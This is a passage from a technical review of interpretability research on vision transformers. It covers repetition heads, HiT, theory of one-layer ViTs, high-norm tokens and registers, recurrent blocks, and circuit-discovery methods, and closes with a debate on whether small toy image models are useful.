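The one head left at the highest $\beta$ seems to mark patches that are repeated elsewhere in the image. To test this, Murphy picked a random patch in each of 1,024 images and pasted 4, 16 or 64 copies of it elsewhere in the image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies increased, and its attention map highlighted the copies. One head in the $\beta = 4$ model responded in the same way, but another showed no consistent shift. Models trained from three random seeds all developed a repetition head at the highest $\beta$.

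The head detects copies of the current patch, which is about half of what an induction circuit does, but there is no evidence that it retrieves what lies next to those copies. The head may be more useful for recognising textures, such as fur or brickwork, where similar patches fill much of the image.

The result shows which message is worth sending when the model is penalized for sending information, and an ordinary ViT has no such penalty. The head is also in the last block, so only one MLP layer can use the mark before the model averages the patches to classify the image. Still, penalizing information is an interesting alternative to removing layers. Murphy's model keeps all 12 blocks, so it is not a toy ViT, but a researcher has only one active head to explain. However, training takes long because each penalty strength needs a new model trained for 1,000 epochs.

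ViTs can also learn to compare whole objects. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) analyses ViTs trained to judge whether two objects are the same and whether two pairs of objects share the same relation. These tasks require comparison, but not induction as the term is used for language models.

### A ViT with separate patches

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, went further and removed all attention between patches. Their Hindered Transformer (HiT) has 12 layers, like an ordinary ViT. In each layer, the CLS token gathers information from the patches through attention, while an MLP layer processes each patch separately. If $\mathbf{c}_l$ is the CLS vector and $\mathbf{X}_l$ holds the patch vectors at layer $l$, the updates are

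$$\mathbf{c}_{l+1} = \mathbf{c}_l + \text{Attn}(\mathbf{c}_l, \mathbf{X}_l), \qquad \mathbf{X}_{l+1} = \mathbf{X}_l + \text{MLP}(\mathbf{X}_l)$$

The CLS token never goes through an MLP layer, so its final vector is a sum with one term for each patch in each layer, plus constants. Applying the classification head to each term shows how much that patch contributed to a class's score in that layer. Adding up each patch's contributions across layers and arranging the totals on the patch grid gives a map of the evidence for that class.

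This design removes most of the routes that make deep ViTs hard to analyse. Each route from a patch to the class scores passes through exactly one head. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, there are 144 routes per patch, compared with about 23 trillion in ViT-Base by the earlier count. The MLP layers still transform each patch nonlinearly, but they do not mix in information from other patches.

The accuracy cost is substantial:

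| Model | Small, top-1 | Base, top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| HiT without pooling | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HiT with pooling | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| DeiT | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| DeiT3 (a later recipe) | 81.4% | 83.6% |

Jeanneret and colleagues call this a reasonable trade-off. The base-sized HiT makes about 50% more errors than DeiT3, which is the fairest comparison because they trained HiT with a similar setup. Part of the gap may come from incomplete training, since the small model gained 2.1 points when they trained it for 600 epochs instead of 300.

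The model pools twice, each time averaging every 2 × 2 square of patches. The main version starts with 8-pixel patches, so its last layers work on regions 32 pixels wide. Pooling raises accuracy by about 3.5 points but makes the evidence maps coarser.

To test the maps, Jeanneret and colleagues started from a blank image and restored its regions in order of importance. A good map should make the predicted class's probability rise early, which gives a larger area under the curve. On ImageNet, the pooled model's own maps scored 0.57. On the same model, Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored 0.49, and attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of successive layers, scored 0.40. Without pooling, HiT's own maps scored 0.65, while Grad-CAM and attention rollout scored 0.36 and 0.39.

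A HiT map is less complete than the formula for a one-layer attention-only toy. The map shows where the evidence was but not which features provided it, as Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge. The toy's colour templates show both. The contributions in a HiT map also depend on the attention weights, which change when any patch changes, so the map divides up the score for one photograph but doesn't give the exact score the model would produce with a patch removed.

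HiT also helps explain why the Prisma toys are so inaccurate. In both the one-layer full toy and HiT without pooling, the CLS token attends only to patches that haven't exchanged information, yet the toy gets 16% accuracy and the small HiT gets 67.8%. Isolated patches therefore can't be the main problem. HiT transforms each patch many times before the last attention layer, and its CLS token attends to the patches 12 times instead of once. Murphy's attention-free model supports the same conclusion, although its 69.2% accuracy is for only 100 classes. HiT and Murphy's model were also probably trained for much longer than the toys.

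### Gathering and combining neighbouring patches

One hypothesis is that ordinary ViTs contain a two-step "composition circuit", loosely modelled on induction. Some heads in an early layer would gather information from the patches around each patch, and other heads in a later layer would combine this information in a single token. An MLP layer might then recognise the combination, such as a green diagonal line in one patch and a green curve in the next, which together might indicate a grasshopper's head.

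The neighbour-attending heads that Yeh and colleagues found are good evidence for the first step. Attention in ordinary ViTs also tends to be more local in early layers and more global in later ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but this doesn't show that the later heads use what the early heads wrote.

The second step may not always be necessary. A head that attends to a neighbouring patch already writes that patch's features into the current token, so the next MLP layer can combine them without another head. A separate combining head would be more useful for objects that span many patches, or in an attention-only model.

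HiT provides indirect evidence that combining neighbouring patches matters. In a variant called HiT-s18, Jeanneret and colleagues replaced average pooling with a learned 3 × 3 convolution, and accuracy after 300 epochs rose from 65.6% to 75.9%. A convolution can treat the patch on the left differently from the patch above, while average pooling weights them equally. But a convolution is not an attention head, and it adds parameters, so this result doesn't show that ordinary ViTs contain composition circuits.

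Murphy's experiment favours, by design, messages that take few nats to send. Signalling repetition takes few nats, while describing a neighbouring patch in detail would take many. So although the last head to survive detected repetition and did not gather neighbours, this is not strong evidence against the hypothesis.

In a two-layer toy model, a researcher could directly test whether second-layer heads depend on first-layer heads that attend to neighbouring patches. The researcher would disable those first-layer heads and check whether any second-layer head attends to different patches as a result. Even if none does, the second-layer heads might still pass on the first-layer heads' output, so the researcher would also need to measure the effect of that path on the class scores. With four heads per layer, there are only 16 pairs of first- and second-layer heads to check.

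### How a one-layer ViT can learn spatial structure

*Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) proves that a simplified one-layer model can learn from data which patches belong together.

Their artificial images are made of patches divided into equal-sized, non-overlapping sets. The model is not given these sets. Each image has a label of +1 or −1. In one randomly chosen set, every patch contains a particular feature with the same sign as the label. In the other sets, most patches contain only noise, but a few contain the feature with a random sign. Because there are many of these other sets, misleading patches can outnumber informative ones.

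The model has one head, whose attention weights $S_{ij}$ depend only on the positions of the patches. For $N$ patches $\mathbf{x}_j$ and a learned vector $\mathbf{v}$, its output is

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\!\left(N \sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{ij}\, \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{x}_j\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = z^p + \nu z$$

Here $p$ is an odd number of at least 3, and $\nu$ is very small. A positive output means a label of +1.

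Suppose that an image has 36 patches in nine sets of four. The informative set contains four copies of the feature with a plus sign. Each of the other eight sets contains one copy with a minus sign and three patches without the feature. Adding everything up gives 4 − 8 = −4, which is the wrong label. If each patch instead attends equally to the patches in its own set, the average is 1 in the informative set and −1/4 in the others. Cubing these averages and adding them up over all the patches, leaving out constant factors and the small linear term, gives

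$$4 \times 1^3 + 32 \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3 = 4 - 0.5 = 3.5$$

The model now gets the right label because cubing gives more weight to sets whose patches agree. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a generalised linear model, which can't group patches, mislabels at least one in eight of these images.

The paper also proves that gradient descent finds the sets. After training, each patch's highest attention scores belong to exactly the patches in its own set, and the model classifies nearly all new images correctly. The paper shows that another one-layer transformer can classify the images without grouping the patches correctly, so the grouping depends on how gradient descent works as well as on the task.

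The learned grouping makes the model easier to adapt. If a second task has the same sets but a different feature, the model can keep its attention scores and learn only a new $\mathbf{v}$. The number of examples it needs then grows no faster than a power of $\log N$, while a method without the grouping needs a number that grows as a power of $N$.

The theorem relies on unusually convenient images, and Jelassi and colleagues report a case where its conclusion fails. They filled the patches with random noise and labeled the images with a small convolutional network. A one-layer ViT learned to predict the labels well, but its position embeddings didn't reveal the groups that the convolutional network used. A toy model can therefore be accurate without learning the structure a researcher expects.

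Their experiments on real images used deeper ViTs. In one, they cut CIFAR-100 images into small blocks and shuffled the blocks in the same way in every image. This greatly reduced the accuracy of two convolutional networks when the blocks were small, but did not change the accuracy of a seven-layer ViT. The ViT's position embeddings looked disordered, but undoing the shuffle showed that patches from nearby parts of the original image had similar embeddings.

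The most useful result for interpretability is that a 12-layer ViT-Tiny trained on ImageNet with attention that depends only on position reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ordinary attention. Each head uses one attention map for all images, so a single plot per head shows everything about where it attends. The result also suggests that fixed patterns, such as attending to neighbours, can replace much of what ordinary attention does.

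Attention that depends only on position wouldn't suit an attention-only toy model. The attention patterns would be fixed, so without normalisation the model would be only a linear classifier of the pixels.

### How a one-layer ViT can learn which patches matter

*A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies attention to content instead of position. Every patch in its images is a noisy copy of one of several patterns. The label depends on which of two particular patterns appears in more patches, and the other patterns are irrelevant. The model has one attention head followed by a two-layer perceptron, and it averages its output over the patches.

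The main quantity is $\alpha$, the average share of patches that support the correct label. If noise and initial errors are small, the number of training images that is enough for perfect classification grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2} \text{ with trained attention}, \qquad \frac{1}{\alpha^4} \text{ with the query and key weights fixed}$$

Halving the share of relevant patches therefore requires about four times as many images if the model can learn where to attend, and 16 times as many if it can't. These are upper bounds, but in experiments on artificial data, the number of images needed grew at close to the predicted rate in both cases.

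Li and colleagues also prove that, during training, almost all of the attention ends up on the patches that support the label. This gives some reason to treat a bright patch on an attention map as evidence. However, the proof assumes that the starting weights already separate the patterns, as they might after pretraining. The Prisma toy models don't meet this condition if they are trained from random weights.

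Li and colleagues ran a test on photographs with a five-block ViT, one layer deeper than the largest Prisma toy. They pasted CIFAR-10 images onto backgrounds of plants, so that about 66% of the patches were relevant. Removing background patches improved accuracy, as the theory predicts. Removing them also helped when the background was misleading because plants appeared behind 90% of the birds in the training set but only 10% of the aeroplanes.

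Each theory covers one of the two parts of the attention score in a one-layer attention-only toy model. Jelassi and colleagues cover the position map, and Li and colleagues cover the match between the patch's content and the template. The models in both theories apply a nonlinear function after attention and classify from all the patches, so the theorems don't apply directly to an attention-only toy model that classifies from the CLS token.

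Later theory has relaxed some of these simplifications. Jelassi and colleagues trained each attention score directly, while *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* (2025) trains the matrix that produces the scores, as in a normal transformer. It proves that a one-layer model can learn which group of variables determines the label. *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (2024) studies when a ViT can overfit its training data and still classify new images well.

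*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer trained to imitate certain "teacher" models can recover the teacher's attention scores and value matrix as well as its outputs. Because training leads to a known internal mechanism, a researcher could check whether an interpretability method finds it. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs and effectively unlimited training data, which is far from training on photographs.

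### What changes during training

The proof by Jelassi and colleagues predicts three stages of training. At first, only the value vector $\mathbf{v}$ changes much, as it aligns with the feature. The attention scores within each set then grow, because the model can't improve further while it adds up patches from all the sets. Once the attention pattern has formed, $\mathbf{v}$ grows again and the error falls towards zero.

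The one-layer attention-only toy may follow a similar order. Moving attention towards a patch changes a class score only if that patch's evidence differs from the average. If all patches provide nearly the same evidence early in training, training will do little to change where the model attends. The evidence templates would then have to develop before the attention templates.

That toy model's 20 checkpoints should make this easy to check. A researcher could calculate both kinds of template at each checkpoint and plot how quickly they grow. But if the checkpoints are a full epoch apart, the first stage might end before the second checkpoint, and someone would have to retrain the model and save it more often.

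Li and colleagues found that a one-layer model trained on artificial data put a steadily larger share of its attention on relevant patches as training progressed, approaching 100%. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* tracks changes in a 12-layer ViT-Tiny.

Sudden changes during training are harder to find in image classifiers than in language models, where a bump in the loss curve appears as induction heads form. Joseph lists the search for similar transitions in ViTs as an open problem, and reports that Praneet Suresh found reconstruction loss a convenient way to detect them. When a model learns to reconstruct images, a researcher can compare its outputs across checkpoints and see which visual details appear when the loss drops. The Prisma ImageNet toys output only class scores, so they don't provide this kind of evidence.

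## Whether findings in toy models hold in full-size models

The best Prisma toy classifies 33% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 78.9% for the ViT-Base that Byra and colleagues trained. The toy must therefore misclassify at least 58% of the images that the ViT-Base gets right. A researcher studying the toy won't find a working version of whatever mechanism the larger model uses to classify those images.

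The two models might also use different methods on the images they both get right. A shallow toy model could recognise a goldfinch from a few yellow patches, while a deep one also uses the shape of the beak and the black on the wing. A correct account of the toy's circuit would then describe a shortcut that plays only a small part in the larger model.

Researchers can judge how serious these problems are by checking how small a model can be and still have a property found in large ViTs.

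### High-norm tokens in the background

In some ViTs, a few patch tokens end up with vectors about ten times as long as the rest. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that these high-norm tokens appear mostly in uniform areas of background. They make up about 2% of the tokens in the largest version of DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels. The CLS token attends to them strongly, so attention maps show bright spots on empty parts of the image.

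High-norm tokens seem to hold information about the whole image at the expense of their own patch. Darcet and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify aircraft types from a single token, and it was right 79.1% of the time with a high-norm token and 17.1% with an ordinary one. Ordinary tokens were better for predicting the token's position in the image, with 41.7% accuracy compared with 22.8% for high-norm tokens. The researchers suggest that a large, well-trained ViT learns which patches are redundant and uses their tokens as storage. When they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

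Of the six sizes of DINOv2 they examined, only the three largest had high-norm tokens, starting with ViT-Large at about 300 million parameters. That would put the phenomenon far out of reach of any toy. But they also found it in Base-sized models from two other families, and Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, found it in smaller ones still. This table combines the two groups' results:

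| Model family | Learns from | Sizes with high-norm tokens | Sizes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | Large, Huge, giant | Tiny, Small, Base |
| DINO | Unlabelled images | – | Small, Base |
| OpenCLIP | Images with captions | Base, Large, Huge, giant | – |
| DeiT3 | Labelled images | Small, Medium, Base, Large, Huge | – |

DeiT3-Small has 22 million parameters, slightly fewer than the three-layer full toy. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that OpenCLIP's Base model had at least as many high-norm tokens as its Huge model. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether these tokens appear. The training method also seems to matter, but neither group could identify the cause.

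### Which toys could have them

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) explains how high-norm tokens arise in OpenCLIP's Base model with 16-pixel patches. They appear after the MLP in layer 6, about halfway through the network, and fewer than ten MLP neurons seem to produce them. To test this, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token moved to the chosen patch. They could also move it to a blank token outside the image, which cleaned up the attention maps without retraining.

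When Jiang and colleagues instead switched these neurons off, the model's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. A toy model without high-norm tokens would therefore lack something that at least one full-size model depends on.

MLP layers have a similar role in some image generators. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that the MLP output in one block lengthened token vectors by a factor of up to 499, while attention changed them much less. Without registers, other generators in the same study had patch vectors of uniform length at every model size.

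An attention-only toy has no MLP neurons, so it could only produce high-norm tokens in some other way. High-norm tokens wouldn't help a one-layer toy, because the CLS token has already done its only round of attention by the time a patch has gathered information from the rest of the image. The smallest toy that could reproduce the mechanism from OpenCLIP is a two-layer model with both attention and MLPs. In the first layer, a background patch would gather information through attention, and the MLP would then lengthen the patch's vector. The CLS token would attend to that patch in the second layer.

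Even a two-layer toy might not develop the mechanism. In the largest DINOv2 model, high-norm tokens appeared only after a third of training, and the toys may not have been trained for long. Vadi's patch-16 toys also lack layer normalisation, which limits the effect of a very long vector in an ordinary ViT. Without it, a vector ten times as long produces keys and values roughly ten times as large, which could outweigh those of the other patches.

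A researcher could check toy models for unusually long patch vectors by measuring the length of every patch vector just before the last layer. Bright background patches on an attention map would not be enough evidence, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found such patches in DINOv2-Large even where the vectors had ordinary lengths.

### A few blocks applied many times

Other results suggest that a deep ViT has a simpler structure than its number of layers implies. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, compared each token's vector across all pairs of layers and found that the layers form a few consecutive groups, within which the vectors stay similar from layer to layer.

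To test whether the layers in a group also do the same job, they built a model called Raptor. It replaces the 12 blocks of DINOv2 ViT-Base with two, three or four, and applies each one several times in a row, for 12 steps in total. They trained Raptor to reproduce the original model's activations after every layer, then trained simple classifiers on its frozen output:

| Model | Distinct blocks | ImageNet top-1 | Segmentation score (mIoU) |
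|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6 |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0 |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Small | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-Base | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5 |

With three blocks, Raptor's imitation of the original model keeps 98% of its accuracy on ImageNet. The imitation is worse at segmentation, which requires labeling every part of the image. Even with four blocks, Raptor scores below the much narrower ViT-Small.

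Jacobs and colleagues also swapped layers in the original DINOv2 model. The model stayed accurate when they replaced a layer with another from the same group, but accuracy collapsed when the replacement came from a different group. This supports the idea that each group repeats one kind of computation. However, Raptor imitated untrained ViTs even better than trained ones, so part of its success must come from the ViTs' architecture rather than anything they learned.

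Before turning to DINOv2, they tried the method on a ViT-Base trained on the small images of CIFAR-100. Two blocks were enough to match that model closely, whereas on DINOv2 two blocks fell 3.3 points short. The pattern from the small experiment therefore held in DINOv2, but was a little weaker there. Only the data was small in the first experiment. The model had the full width and depth of ViT-Base, so the result is not evidence about models with few layers.

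Reused blocks also work without a larger model to imitate. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, trained several designs from scratch on ImageNet, including a four-block Raptor. Their own design, reViT, has a single block with four sets of MLP weights. At each step, a small network blends the four sets into one, in proportions that depend only on how far through the model the step comes. Two of these models are almost the same size as Prisma toys:

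| Model | Distinct blocks | Steps | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full toy | 4 | 4 | 29.9 | 33% |
| Raptor | 4 | 12 | 29.9 | 82.8% |
| Full toy | 3 | 3 | 22.8 | 28% |
| reViT | 1, with four sets of MLP weights | 12 | 23.6 | 83.0% |
| DeiT3 ViT-Base | 12 | 12 | 86.6 | 82.8% |

The four-layer toy and the four-block Raptor have the same number of blocks and parameters, but Raptor is 50 points more accurate. Layer normalisation and a better training recipe probably explain part of the gap, and Raptor's extra steps probably explain much of the rest.

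Attention-only toys leave out the MLPs, whose weights seem to need to vary with depth more than attention weights do. In a version of reViT as wide as ViT-Small, the attention weights are the same at every step. The model reached 70.6% with one set of MLP weights and 78.2% with four, close to the standard model's 79.9%. At this width, then, a model can reuse its attention weights throughout and perform nearly as well as the standard model if its MLP weights change from step to step.

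### The same head at different depths

Recurrent models also allow a test that ordinary ViTs don't, because the same head operates at every depth. Byra and colleagues tracked where the CLS token attends most strongly in their single-block model and counted how often that point fell on the object in the photograph. For the best head, this happened most often around the middle of the 12 steps, then less often in later steps, while the model's classification accuracy kept rising.

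They also removed 60% of the independent directions in the matrix that produces the values. The model retained about 54% accuracy when they made a separate choice of which directions to keep for each step, but about 23% when they kept the same directions for all steps, so different steps evidently depend on different parts of the matrix.

Both results are reasons not to assume that a head's label in a toy model applies in a larger one. If a head in a two-layer toy model attends to the main object, a head with identical weights in a deep model might do so only at certain depths, because it receives different token vectors at each depth. A description of the weights, such as "gives high scores to yellow patches", is more likely to hold in another model than a description of the head's role, but only if that model encodes yellow in the same direction.

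### Finding circuits in full-size models

Researchers can now also look for circuits in a full-size ViT without going through a toy at all. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues did this in *Seeing Through Circuits* with a ViT-Base and the Base version of OpenCLIP with 32-pixel patches. Their method, Vi-CD, treats each attention head and each MLP layer as a node, and looks for the connections between nodes that the model needs to recognise a class:

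1. Take 128 photographs of the class that the model classifies correctly. Make a copy of each in which an image-editing model has replaced the object with plausible background.
2. Run the model on both versions and save the output of every head and MLP layer.
3. Go through the connections one at a time, replacing the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the edited copy. If the score for the class hardly changes, drop the connection from the circuit.
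4. Measure the model's accuracy when only the remaining connections carry the original signal.

On ViT-Base, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections were nearly perfectly accurate on their class. The best rival method needed about ten times as many connections to do comparably well. Because the edited images keep the original background, the circuits show how the model uses the object but omit anything it infers from the surroundings.

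These circuits are still large compared with a toy model. In the simplified graph that Żukowska and colleagues use, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 2,041 possible connections, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 200. Counted the same way, an entire four-layer full toy has 105 connections and a two-layer one has 33.

The circuits also vary from run to run. The researchers repeated the search 20 times for each class with different photographs, and only 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least 90% of runs. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable. The researchers take the variation as a sign that the model has several overlapping ways to recognise the same class, but they note that small random differences during the search can build up.

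Circuits can be used to defend CLIP models against text attacks. Writing a word on a photograph often makes these models classify the image as the word instead of the object. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for this behaviour and suppressed the signals that the text adds to them. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal photographs fell from 57.0% to 55.8%.

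### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a different approach, which builds circuits from features that people can recognise. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of three models: an ordinary ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. They then described about 6,600 of the features by hand. Each of their circuits is a set of features in successive layers, linked by estimates of how strongly each feature affects the next.

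They measure a circuit's faithfulness by how much of the class score it recovers. If $m$ is the score for the class minus the average score over all classes, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{no features})}{m(\text{all features}) - m(\text{no features})}$$

The figures below average this over circuits of different sizes. Gradients in ViTs are noisy, and correcting them made a large difference:

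| Model | Random features | Before gradient correction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 30.2% | 74.2% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 27.5% | 64.1% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 27.0% | 52.2% | 82.3% |

These percentages are not comparable with the accuracy of the Vi-CD circuits, because a circuit can recover most of a class's score while another class still scores higher.

One circuit shows how a ViT-Base recognises a Granny Smith apple. In layers 0 to 5, the most important features respond to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and determines much of the final answer.

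The team also used circuits to find misleading cues that the model relied on. For example, freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and one circuit for that class included a graffiti feature. Removing such features for seven classes made the model better at telling real examples from images that showed only the misleading cue. The score for this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

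### What a toy could still explain

Neither method explains how a component works. The residual replacement model skips the attention and MLP layers and estimates only how features before a layer affect features after it. It also averages each feature over all patches, so it can't show that information moved from one patch to another. Vi-CD does identify individual heads, but only as senders. It treats all the heads in a layer as a single receiver, so it can't show which head uses a signal, or whether the signal affects that head's queries, keys or values.

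Curve detection is a good example of what remains to be explained. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces it in the ViT from colour contrasts in layer 0 to lines in layer 1, simple curves in layer 2 and more complex curves in layer 3. Two lines could become a curve in at least two ways. An MLP layer could combine them within one patch, or an attention head could first bring in a line from the neighbouring patch. A researcher could test which happens in a toy model by switching off the four heads in a layer one at a time and checking whether that layer's curve features still respond.

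A four-layer toy has just enough layers for the whole sequence. The sequence may also be common, since InceptionV1, which has no attention heads, builds curves from lines in a similar way. The heads that Yeh and colleagues found attending to neighbouring patches were also in early layers. Findings about such early processing seem the most likely to hold in both toy and full-size models. Toys are much less promising for studying later features, such as a Granny Smith feature that first appears in layer 9.

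A toy model with enough layers to detect curves may not use them as a full-size model does. A ViT-Base can use four layers to detect curves because it has eight more for recognising objects. A four-layer toy has to produce its class scores after the fourth layer, so training may favour colours and textures that separate many classes at once. Before studying how a toy detects curves, a researcher should test it on drawings of curves at different angles to check that some of its features respond to them.

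Toys can also help to test circuit-finding methods. The two-layer attention-only toy has only 15 connections in the graph that Vi-CD uses, which makes 32,768 possible circuits. A computer could try all of them on a class that the toy recognises reliably, then compare the smallest accurate circuits with those that Vi-CD finds. The variation between runs reflects real redundancy if several circuits work equally well, and a fault in the search if only one does. An exhaustive check is impossible for the 2,041 connections in ViT-Base. The toy is useful here even if it recognises photographs differently from a large model, because the experiment tests only the method.

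### The debate over small image models

The post accompanying Joseph's 2024 release of the toys called interpretability work beyond language crucial for safety because advanced AI systems would handle images as well as text. The reader who doubted that mechanistic interpretability had yet proved useful considered such work a reasonable way to diversify research, but objected to the word "crucial". The reader compared the argument to saying that fusion research can't only study building power plants in the United States. Many countries will eventually need fusion plants, but first somebody has to show that one can work. The reader also saw little reason to expect methods that worked on language to fail on images.

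Another reader, who favoured image models partly because they are small, replied that some discoveries might be easier to make in image models and then carry over to language models. The reader's main example was Stable Diffusion, which generates impressive images from text but is tiny compared with language models. One of its components, an autoencoder that compresses images, is even smaller.

This reader also pointed out that for some image tasks researchers know exactly what the ideal output is. An autoencoder, for instance, should return the image it was given. Nobody knows the ideal scores for the next word in a text, so researchers can judge only roughly whether a component's effect on those scores makes sense.

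The reader also argued that language comes with familiar categories, which may tempt researchers to divide a model's computation into parts that already have names. Images contain much structure that people can see but have no words for, so image models could force researchers to develop better methods.

Later results partly answer the first reader. Żukowska and colleagues used circuits to protect a CLIP model against being misled by written words, and the residual replacement model revealed a classifier's reliance on graffiti. Both are modest but practical uses of interpretability in full-size image models.

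The second reader's arguments also favour full-size image models over the Prisma toys. The toys output familiar class names and have no known ideal scores. The reader also valued image models because they would give researchers a model of manageable size without sacrificing realism. ViT-Base comes much closer to that than a toy does, because it classifies photographs well and, with 87 million parameters, is small next to a modern language model.
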